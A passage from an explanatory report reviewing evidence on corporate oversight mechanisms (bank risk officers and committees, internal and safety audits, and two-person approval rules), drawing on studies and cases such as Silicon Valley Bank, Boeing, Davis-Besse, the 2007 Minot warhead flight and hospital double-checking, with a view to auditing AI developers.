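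Pernell and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that many risk officers saw their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, rather than keeping risk low. Suppose a bank's rules allow it to risk losing $100 million, and its current business risks only $60 million. A cautious officer would be glad of the $40 million margin, but one who wants the best risk-adjusted return may see it as unused capacity and help the traders find a profitable use for it.

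The other explanation is that once a bank has a specialist in charge of risk, its other managers may feel less need to restrain themselves. This resembles what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people who have done something virtuous feel freer to do something less virtuous. Davies and Zhivitskaya had a similar worry about the Three Lines Model.

Both explanations are plausible, but banks may also appoint risk officers because they plan to trade more derivatives and need someone who understands them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management. Holding more derivatives also does not always mean taking more risk, since some offset other positions. The link between risk officers and derivatives is a good reason to ask what a risk officer is trying to maximise, but it is weaker evidence that the appointment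 itself made banks riskier.

### When the law requires them

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act required every listed bank holding company with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The Federal Reserve's rules under the act also required companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer.

The committee had to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least quarterly. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to have experience of it. The officer had to know how to assess a bank's risks and had to report to both the chief executive and the committee. Companies had until 2015 to comply. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for a committee to $50 billion.

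The law gave researchers a group of banks that adopted these structures because they had to, which earlier studies lacked. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared these banks with others in two ways. They studied 94 companies between 2005 and 2015 and measured risk mainly by how much share prices moved from day to day.

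The first comparison uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at banks that already had a committee from the change at banks that had to add one, and treats what remains as the effect of the committee. Suppose daily price swings fall from 3% to 2% at banks that had to add a committee, and from 3% to 1.8% at banks that already had one. Something other than the new committees, such as the end of the crisis, must then explain most of the fall.

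Fifty-two companies were above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed and when it took effect, and 14 of them did not yet comply with the committee requirement. Risk fell at these 14 after the law, but it fell at least as much at the 38 that already complied. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant effect of the new committees on price swings.

The sample for chief risk officers was much smaller. Only 4 of the 23 companies above $50 billion had to appoint one, and their price swings ended up higher than those of the other 19 by about 23% of the typical level, so the officers appeared to have increased risk.

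That result is fragile. The method works only if risk in the two groups would have followed similar paths without the law, but risk rose more during the crisis at the banks that already had these structures. Their risk therefore had more room to fall afterwards, which could make the four other banks look worse by comparison. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the apparent increase was no longer significant.

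Their second method was regression discontinuity. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, except that only the larger one must have a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop abruptly at the $10 billion threshold. The researchers found no significant drop among companies with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. They could not run a useful version of this test for chief risk officers, because only three banks near the $50 billion threshold met their criteria.

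Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that neither structure had a causal effect on risk near the thresholds. They also tried other measures, including tail risk, derivatives trading and an estimate of each bank's chance of default. The default estimate gave a significant result for committees in only some versions of the analysis. With 14 banks in one group and 4 in the other, the study could easily miss an effect as modest as the one Ellul and Yerramilli report. It is good evidence against a large benefit from requiring a committee, but provides little evidence about requiring a chief risk officer.

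The average banking company used the word "risk" 170 times in its 2005 filing and 322 times in its 2015 filing. Balasubramanyan and colleagues note that the increase could reflect real attention to risk or just an effort to appear attentive.

### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | What it examined | Who chose the structure | Main outcome |
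|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | The officer's rank and pay, and the committee's experience and activity | The bank | Share-price falls on the worst days |
| Aebi and colleagues | Whom the officer reported to, and how often the committee met | The bank | Shareholders' returns in the crisis |
| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank appointed an officer | The bank | Holdings of newer derivatives |
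| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the bank had the required committee or officer | Congress and the Federal Reserve | Daily share-price swings |

A bank whose directors worry about risk may recruit an experienced chief risk officer, pay her well and listen when she objects. A bank that appoints one only because the law requires it can give the title to someone junior and carry on as before. A study that only records whether a bank has a chief risk officer will put both banks in the same group. If the first bank is safer, the reason may be the officer, the directors, or both.

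Voluntary adoption alone does not seem to make a risk committee effective. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a study by Hines and Peters of financial institutions that formed risk committees between 1994 and 2008, before the law required them, which found the effect largely symbolic. A board can adopt a committee for appearances even when no law requires one, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

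The studies also define "chief risk officer" differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included chief credit officers and chief lending officers with company-wide responsibility, which is partly why every company in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. The Cleveland study counted only officers with "risk" in their title. Some of the banks it counted as newly appointing one may already have had someone doing much of the job, in which case the law changed less than it seemed to.

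The outcomes can also move in opposite directions. A capable officer might let a bank trade more derivatives while limiting its losses on very bad days. Pernell and colleagues would record more risk at that bank, while Ellul and Yerramilli would record less.

A 2009 study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, also suggests that the risk officer's standing matters. It found fewer defaults at lenders where risk managers received a larger share of the pay given to top executives. Defaults are a more direct sign of careless lending than share prices. The title probably does little by itself, but authority, access to the board and an active committee may help somewhat. No study has yet compared banks that had to give their risk officers real authority with similar banks that did not.

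### Silicon Valley Bank

Official investigations of failed companies can show what happens inside a committee, which statistics of this kind cannot, but they cover only companies where something went wrong.

Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size during 2020 and 2021 because technology companies deposited so much money with it. It put much of the money into long-term bonds backed by the American government, which were safe from default but lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on the sale of some bonds, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day.

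The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The previous one left the role in April, and her successor arrived around the end of the year. The bank's assets exceeded $200 billion, far above the level at which federal rules require one. But the vacancy cannot explain the whole failure, because the bank had bought most of the bonds while the post was filled.

The Federal Reserve's inquiry, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limit on long-term interest rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its model's assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. This lowered the measured risk without any bond sales. According to the review, the directors did not receive adequate information from management and did not hold executives to account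 for managing risk. Executives' bonuses depended on short-term profits and share returns, with no measure of risk.

The bank reported to shareholders that its risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021. On the measures used by Ellul and Yerramilli and by Aebi and colleagues, the committee would count as very active. But committees also meet more often when a company is already in trouble, so frequent meetings can be a sign of trouble as well as a protection against it.

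### BP

BP had a board committee for safety before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, whose members were non-executive directors. BP had also had a clear warning in March 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had paid too little attention to process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and major leaks. The panel also found that BP had relied too much on its record of personal injuries, such as those from falls and vehicle accidents.

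The panel wanted an independent expert to monitor progress and report to the board for at least five years. BP appointed one of the panel's members to follow up its recommendations at BP's American refineries, so the board's best independent source of information covered the part of the company where the last disaster had happened.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, killing eleven people. Before the blowout, the crew had reduced the pressure in the well to test whether the cement at the bottom would hold back the oil and gas. The readings showed that it would not, but the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig explained them away and carried on.

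*Deep Water*, the presidential commission's January 2011 report on the spill, blamed management failures at BP and its contractors. Several of their decisions had saved time or money while increasing the danger, and BP had no reliable process for assessing the combined risk. On the day of the explosion, senior managers were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. The Baker panel had warned about this kind of reassuring figure.

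In September 2010 BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, responded by announcing a safety and operational risk division, with its own experts in BP's operating businesses and the authority to intervene in their technical work. This suggests he thought BP had needed staff who could object while the work was going on, as well as a safety committee that could ask questions in London.

### Boeing

Boeing's board had no committee devoted to aircraft safety when two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

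Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. Directors there are rarely personally liable for failing to oversee a company. Shareholders must show that the board made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or that it had such a system and consciously ignored the warnings. In September 2021, in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claims against the directors to go ahead.

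Her ruling relied on internal documents that the shareholders had obtained. The audit committee was responsible for overseeing risk but, on the shareholders' account, did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. The full board had no set time for discussing it and did not require managers to report on it, so managers decided what the board heard. After the first crash, the directors' first call about it was optional and took place more than three weeks later. The judge had to assume at this stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the case never went to trial. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

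The ruling makes it harder for a Delaware board to leave its company's most dangerous activity off the agenda, but it sets a low standard. A board largely meets that standard if it creates a committee, receives regular reports and makes an honest effort to read them, even if the reports are poor.

Boeing had created an aerospace safety committee in August 2019, before the ruling, and in the settlement it agreed to add a director with experience of aviation safety. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. It blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and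 oversight. The workers should have recorded the panel's removal, which would have triggered an inspection, but investigators found no record.

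## Do internal audits find what management misses?

Internal auditors are supposed to notice a gap like Boeing's missing repair record before it causes an accident. Companies with skilled internal auditors seem to have less executive misconduct, but there is much less evidence that auditors find physical dangers. Before several disasters, they either approved work that later proved inadequate or reported problems to managers who did too little about them.

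### Audited and unaudited units

Auditors go to the riskiest parts of a company first, so a simple comparison of audited and unaudited units could make audits look harmful. To avoid this, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, matched audited business units with similar unaudited ones in the same company and compared how risk changed in each. A recession or a new chief executive would affect both units in a pair. Heads of the audited units reported a greater fall in risk and a greater improvement in performance than heads of the unaudited units.

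Both outcomes are perceptions, rated by the people who ran the units. A manager who has just spent weeks answering auditors' questions may feel safer even if nothing has changed.

The reported fall in risk was larger at companies whose audit teams had been through a quality assurance review, which checks whether the auditors themselves follow professional standards. The IIA's *Internal Audit Quality Assurance and Improvement* describes a 2015 survey in which only 34% of chief audit executives said they fully met the profession's requirement for a quality programme. Many of the others had not told their audit committees.

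Carcello and colleagues also found larger improvements where the company used internal audit to train future managers. Other researchers consider this practice a weakness, because an auditor who hopes for a job in a division has a reason to go easy on the people who run it. In an experiment in *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting*, participants thought executives were less likely to manipulate profits when the auditors were not managers in training, though the effect depended partly on how often the auditors checked. Both findings may be right, since a future manager may be good at getting a unit to fix its problems but bad at exposing a senior executive.

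### Skill, independence and misconduct

The best evidence on actual events comes from a doctoral dissertation, *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013), which used the IIA's survey data on 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. Ege scored each audit team on its experience, professional certificates, training and size, on whether it reported to the audit committee, and on whether the company used it to train managers. He then counted cases in which executives faced credible allegations of deliberate wrongdoing, such as accounting fraud or bribery, that led to government enforcement or a settled shareholder lawsuit.

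Companies with better internal audit teams had fewer cases of misconduct, even after Ege allowed for the quality of their boards, audit committees and external auditors. The yearly chance of misconduct at an average company was 1.6%. If the audit team was one standard deviation better than average and the company was otherwise the same, the chance was about 0.5 percentage points lower, or roughly 30% lower in relative terms.

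Ege then separated the auditors' competence from their objectivity, meaning their freedom from bias. Only competence made a significant difference, and of the six individual measures, only the share of auditors with a professional certificate did. Companies caught in misconduct tended to have less competent auditors during it, and afterwards they hired more experienced and better certified ones. Boards apparently thought their auditors had lacked skill, although a company that is careless in general may also neglect its auditors.

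Another limitation is that the study could count only misconduct that came to light. Ege's figures understate the effect of good auditors if those auditors expose more wrongdoing to the public, and overstate it if they help companies deal with wrongdoing quietly.

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, reached a different conclusion about independence. They found that the competence and independence of internal auditors were associated with better financial reporting only when a company had both. They argued that an auditor must be able to find an error and willing to report it, so more of one quality cannot make up for a lack of the other. They surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at large American companies about the 2009 financial year. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit staff, and independence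 by the audit committee's influence over the auditors compared with management's.

The outcome these studies measure is stronger evidence than an opinion but weaker than a recorded event. Accountants have to estimate some items, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and executives can raise reported profits by choosing favourable estimates. Researchers predict what these items should add up to and treat a large departure from the prediction as a sign of manipulation. The sign is rough because an unusual year can also produce a large departure.

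The two studies probably disagree because they measured independence differently. Ege relied on formal facts such as the reporting line, but by 2004 more than 90% of the audit teams in his sample reported to the audit committee, so the reporting line was little help in telling good auditors from bad ones. Ege suggests that the audit teams at all his companies may have been independent enough. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* cites an earlier survey in which 96% of heads of internal audit said they reported to the audit committee, and it warns that this arrangement can be ceremonial. Ege quotes an audit committee member who said of his company's head of internal audit that "in reality, he reports to the CEO".

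A British study, *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, also found that competent auditors did more than independent ones to discourage companies from inflating their profits. All three studies therefore suggest that auditors' skill matters, but only one suggests that real independence does.

### Whom internal auditors serve

The accounting scholar Mélanie Roussy interviewed 42 internal auditors in Quebec's public sector for a study published in 2013. Although they were supposed to work for audit committees that oversaw management, most regarded the organisation's top manager as the person they served. They saw their job as helping that manager run things better and protecting him or her from trouble, which sometimes meant keeping the organisation's secrets. Few thought of themselves mainly as watchdogs. This loyalty to management did not require bribes or threats, though private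 companies may differ.

Other auditors come under direct pressure. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 North American chief audit executives for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). Just over half said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding. About half said that someone had told them to stay away from a high-risk area, which may be more effective because it leaves no finding to suppress. These figures rely on the auditors' own recollections and don't show how many complied.

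Reporting directly to the board may even make auditors more timid. In a 2010 experiment, Carolyn Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose asked experienced internal auditors to judge the risk of fraud at a company. Those reporting to the audit committee gave lower estimates than those reporting to management. They felt more threatened by what might happen to them if they took bad news to the board. In the experiment, as at most companies, executives still had a lot of influence over an auditor's career.

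Still, internal auditors sometimes find what executives are hiding. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, began to look into odd entries in its accounts. She reported day to day to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, who was directing an accounting fraud and asked her to postpone the audit. She carried on, and a colleague, Gene Morse, got access to the accounting system and searched its individual entries. They found that WorldCom had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments, which made a loss look like a profit. Cooper took the evidence to the chairman of the audit committee, and on 25 June the company disclosed $3.8 billion in false entries.

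Arthur Andersen, the external auditor, missed the fraud. Cooper's internal audit team also missed it for more than a year, because it mostly examined how efficiently the business ran and left the accounts to Andersen. The team uncovered the fraud once it could read the original accounting entries and Cooper was willing to go over Sullivan's head.

### What safety auditors examine

An auditor can trace false accounts through their entries, but a corroded pipe may not show up in any document. Safety audits are therefore a closer comparison than financial audits for AI developers, whose auditors would have to judge whether a safeguard works. The comparison is still imperfect, because most safety auditors belong to a safety or quality department that answers to executives, so they are internal auditors only in the loose sense.

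In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions from such audits. Corrective actions are the changes auditors ask for after finding a fault, and these dealt much more with documents and procedures than with hazards that could injure someone. Hutchinson, a safety specialist, said on the podcast The Safety of Work that he had become disillusioned with how much safety work he had to do, because "it wasn't helping".

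The pattern fits what *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (Blewett and O'Keeffe, 2011) found in audits of workplace safety systems. Companies produced paperwork for the audit and pursued a good score as a goal in itself. Some auditors lacked skill or independence, and workers had little part in the process. Michael Power had already described the same kind of ritual in schools and hospitals. Still, a missing document can matter, as it did at Boeing, and a site with sound equipment will naturally have mostly paperwork left to correct.

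The March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows how checking a document differs from testing a control. During a start-up, workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, a supervisor had initialled the start-up procedure to confirm that the control valves had passed their tests, although technicians had not finished testing them. An auditor who read the procedure would have found a completed form. An auditor could have tested a control by triggering the tower's high-level alarm, which did not sound on the day of the explosion.

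Testing costs more than reviewing documents and can interrupt production, which is one reason auditors do less of it. A test also covers only the moment it is done, while a document can cover months if the people who filled it in were honest and careful.

### Problems that auditors missed or managers ignored

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The platform's permit-to-work system, a set of forms that tells each shift which equipment is out of use, should have prevented this. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) found that workers had habitually ignored parts of the system. Managers had heard of few problems and concluded that the system was working.

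A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. A worker had died there in 1987 after a similar failure of communication between shifts, and the inspector concluded that the company had learned its lessons. Cullen judged such inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use".

A 1983 audit of Piper Alpha's fire protection did identify a problem with the fire pumps. The crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the pumps could not suck a diver in. The auditors recommended leaving them on automatic unless divers were working close to the intakes, but the platform's managers did not adopt the recommendation. The pumps were on manual on the night of the fire, and nobody could reach the controls to start them.

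Texas City's managers had also received plenty of warnings. An audit in 2003 described the refinery's equipment as poor and its budget as too small to deal with the known risks. The Chemical Safety Board found that other audits and surveys had identified serious problems, and that BP's response was typically "too little, too late". James Baker's panel found that BP's auditors concentrated on whether each refinery had the management systems the law required, and paid little attention to whether the systems worked. The panel also criticised the auditors' qualifications and found that the same faults came up in audit after audit.

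Gyenes's conference paper on process safety auditing describes an industrial incident in which reviewers reported warning signs to managers, who took no action. In another incident, at a chemical plant, the company's own auditors and an outside team both failed to notice that staff had not properly identified the plant's hazards. *Why safety audits fail*, an article in the trade magazine HSM, describes handsomely bound audit reports that go unused, with the columns for who must act and by when left blank.

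Accident reports make audits look worse than they are. Investigators already know which valve or alarm failed, so they can easily say what an auditor should have noticed. *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) analyses how investigators compare the real audit with an imaginary one that would have prevented the accident. *Is It Time, in the Process Industry, to Question the Limits* (Le Coze and Dupré) includes the same "retrospective fallacy" among the reasons researchers still argue over Perrow's theory.

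### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio noticed that a metal tube on top of the reactor had moved. They cleared away the deposits around it and found a hole roughly the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water, which was under about 150 times atmospheric pressure when the reactor was running.

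The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. Some of the water had leaked through cracks in the tube, and the acid had collected on the lid for years. Signs of this appeared well before 2002. From 1999, rust particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters so quickly that staff had to change them every couple of days. In 2000, engineers photographed reddish-brown deposits spilling out of openings around the lid. They tried to wash the lid with hot water, ran out of time and restarted the reactor with some deposits still in place.

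Several groups could have found the damage. Quality assurance auditors at FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, reviewed the work done in 2000 and praised the engineers for their persistence in getting the lid clean. Review teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations missed the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had inspectors stationed at the plant and regarded it as a good performer.

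The regulator came close to finding out in 2001. After another plant discovered dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the regulator asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. In its letters to the regulator, it gave a misleadingly favourable account of earlier inspections, although video recordings showed that deposits had hidden part of the lid. The regulator drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, then agreed to a compromise date in February. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had given false information and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

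A task force set up by the regulator concluded in 2002 that the damage had been preventable, and that the company, the industry and the regulator had all failed to follow up what they already knew. Several layers of review did little good because the reviewers gathered no evidence of their own, and most relied on the company's statements that its engineers had inspected and cleaned the lid. One reviewer with a camera and the authority to insist on seeing bare metal would have been more useful than another committee reading the same records.

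### What auditors need to do the job

The evidence is strongest for technical skill, although the statistical studies measured it crudely, by certificates and hourly pay. Neither measure would show whether an auditor can judge a test of an AI model's hacking ability. Research on audits of computer systems is a little closer to that task, and Schuett cites two such studies. Steinbart and colleagues found that these audits can improve information security, and Stoel and colleagues linked the quality of the audits to the auditors' technical competence. Stoel's group also found that good relations with the people being audited helped, which is in some tension with the usual advice that auditors keep their distance.

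No statistical study discussed here isolates the effect of access to raw data, so the case for access depends on individual failures and successes. These examples are persuasive because they show how access made a difference. Cooper's team found the fraud in the original accounting entries, and video recordings from Davis-Besse contradicted the company's letters.

The case for protecting internal auditors from dismissal rests mostly on common sense, and the evidence for it is weaker than professional standards suggest. Abbott and colleagues found that auditors did better when the audit committee had real influence over them, but the study measured several kinds of influence together, so it cannot show how much the power to dismiss matters. Roussy's interviews suggest that a formal guarantee would not be enough if auditors still saw the top manager as their client.

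The evidence that a larger budget helps is weaker still. Ege found that a team's size had no significant effect once he controlled for its other qualities. Too little money can stop auditors from testing anything, but a large team may spend its time checking more forms.

Professional standards place less emphasis on what happens after an audit, and several of the worst failures happened at that stage. The auditors at Piper Alpha and Texas City had reported serious dangers to people who could have dealt with them. A board that protects its auditors and gives them full access still has to set a deadline for each repair and check whether managers met it.

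## Does requiring two people to agree prevent errors and abuse?

Multi-party authorisation blocks an action until two or more people have approved it, whereas internal auditors usually examine an action after it has been taken. Organisations use it to catch honest mistakes and to prevent anyone from stealing or sabotaging something alone. The evidence that it catches mistakes is weaker than its popularity suggests, and there is very little data on how well it stops a determined insider.

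### Missiles, payments and keys

The two officers who launch an American Minuteman missile sit too far apart for one of them to turn both keys, and a crew at another site normally has to turn its keys as well. People who maintain nuclear weapons also work in pairs, and each must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). These rules govern how crews carry out an order, but the American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

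In banks, one employee enters a payment and another compares it with the customer's instruction before releasing it. Bankers call this the four-eyes principle. Large payments may need a third approval.

Cryptographers can enforce the rule with mathematics. A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder unlock data or sign a transaction, and in 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide one among several people. Suppose the secret is 7, and Ann, Ben and Carla each receive a point on the line y = 7 + 3x. Ann gets (1, 10), Ben gets (2, 13) and Carla gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. Ann can't learn anything about the secret from her point alone, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic based on remainders. The internet's address system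 has a similar safeguard for its master key, which no one can use unless at least three of seven appointed keyholders take part.

A second person can catch an error only if they understand the task and look at the evidence themselves. To stop a wrongdoer, they only have to refuse, provided the wrongdoer cannot go ahead without them. A key split between two people meets this condition, but a hospital rule that two nurses must check a drug does not, because one nurse can still give the injection alone.

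### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of faulty actions. If their misses are independent, the second misses 1% of the faulty actions that the first lets through, so together they miss 0.01%, or 100 in a million.

Now suppose he is bound to miss a tenth of the errors she misses, perhaps because both rely on the same wrong document. He misses those 1,000 and 1% of the other 9,000, or 90. Together they miss 1,090 in a million, or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times as many as before. Adding a third checker who relies on the same document reduces the total only to about 1,001. When checkers share a source of error, the organisation gains more by removing it than by hiring another checker.

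Extra checkers also block more good actions. If each of two checkers independently refuses 2% of good actions, both approve about 96% (0.98 × 0.98), so the pair blocks about 4%.

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a mistaken payment because they all misunderstood the payment software in the same way. The bank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Staff had to change three settings to keep the rest of the loan from going out, and all three approvers thought changing one was enough. Some lenders kept about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for the bank two years later.

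This arithmetic does not apply to theft, because a thief can choose when to make a request and sometimes who reviews it. If each colleague has a 1% chance of approving a request without reading it, and the thief can ask 100 colleagues, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company can prevent this by assigning the approver and recording every refusal.

A thief can also deceive the approvers. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The signers held separate keys, but they all reviewed transactions on the same web page, which the hackers had tampered with. The page displayed a routine transfer, and the signers unknowingly approved a different one.

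### How redundancy backfires

Scott Sagan's 1993 history of nuclear close calls supported Perrow. After the attacks of September 2001, when American officials were adding guards at nuclear sites, Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons.

Adding a second person or a backup can fail to make a system safer for three reasons. The first is a common cause, a single fault that defeats several protections together. Each added guard, for example, might secretly work for the attackers, and one insider can undo the work of everyone else. The second is shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. The third is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because a backup exists. The joints in the space shuttle's boosters had two rubber seals, and some engineers tolerated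 damage to the first because they counted on the second, but the cold on the morning of the *Challenger* launch stiffened both.

In Sagan's simple model of shirking, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied that nobody had measured the size of this drop and that the result depends heavily on it. He tried models in which each new guard lowers the others' chances by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

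| Number of guards | Each loses 15 percentage points per extra guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15% of the remaining chance (Bunn) | Each loses 5% of the remaining chance (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the proportional models more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes the other five useless. In all three models, adding a second guard helps. Bunn also noted that a small force may have too few people for a two-person rule, so a larger force can make an insider easier to stop. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may also run away, while a stronger force might stay and fight.

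Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system to test Sagan's three hypotheses. The results supported the hypotheses about common causes and shirking, but not the one about overcompensation. However, a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. In a 2017 transcript from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both men realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

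### Six nuclear missiles on the wrong aircraft

In August 2007 the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana, after removing their nuclear warheads. The missiles travelled in racks of six, one under each wing of a B-52 bomber. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes how six warheads went with them.

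Staff at Minot had decided to replace one of the two racks of missiles originally scheduled to be sent. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for their daily work, so the crews' list still included a rack whose warheads nobody had removed. Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside.

Four groups should have caught the mistake: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. If four checks were independent and each missed 1% of errors, only one error in 100 million would get past all of them. But the storage crew did not check properly, and the other three groups did not follow the procedure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the aircrew inspected only one rack, which happened to be the harmless one. The bomber flew to Barksdale,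 where the missiles sat for nine hours until a crew came to unload them, followed the procedure and found the warheads.

The checks had weakened over several years, and inspectors had missed every change. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work began, but crews had started attaching the trailer before it was finished. Staff had once marked harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but now used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had dropped a rule that each crew sign for the weapons by serial number when it handed them over. Some crew members thought they could "verify" the payload without going to look at it.

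The crews skipped their checks largely for the same reason: they believed the missiles were harmless, so checking seemed pointless. Shirking may also have contributed, but the Defense Science Board did not establish that any crew skipped its check because it trusted another. The years of small shortcuts look more like the drift that Vaughan described at NASA than like Sagan's overcompensation.

The Board recommended bringing back the signed handovers and storing armed missiles separately from all others. Separate storage is probably the better protection, since it removes the chance of confusion and does not depend on anyone's attention. The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) found that the service had paid less attention to its nuclear mission since 1991. Even so, Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that three and a half years after the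 flight, the Board advised the Air Force to inspect its nuclear units less often.

### Nurses checking each other

Hospitals provide the best measurements, because nurses give thousands of doses and many hospitals require a second nurse to check them. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required two nurses to check most drugs separately, without telling each other the drug or the dose.

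The policy applied to 3,563 of the doses. Two nurses checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In another 92.5%, one nurse told the other some of the information to be checked, such as the name of the drug. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 when the check was incomplete or missing, counting every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the researchers found no significant effect of double-checking on the number of errors or their likely severity. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

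Judged by signatures alone, compliance might have looked excellent. The study can't be used to judge whether independent checks work, because the nurses hardly ever did any. However, there were fewer errors when nurses chose to double-check a drug that the policy exempted (29 per 100 doses, against 37). They may have asked for help when they felt unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful, but they may also have been more careful in general.

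*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found similarly weak evidence for double-checking. Only three studies were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. None of the 13 examined whether it reduced harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that promotes double checks, responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were lacking but still recommended independent checks for selected drugs. An older randomised trial on real wards offers some support for its position, recording 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one.

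A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested properly independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, using simulated drug rounds with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs caught 78%. If each nurse in a pair had independently caught 66%, the pair would have caught about 89%, so the second check produced roughly half the expected improvement.

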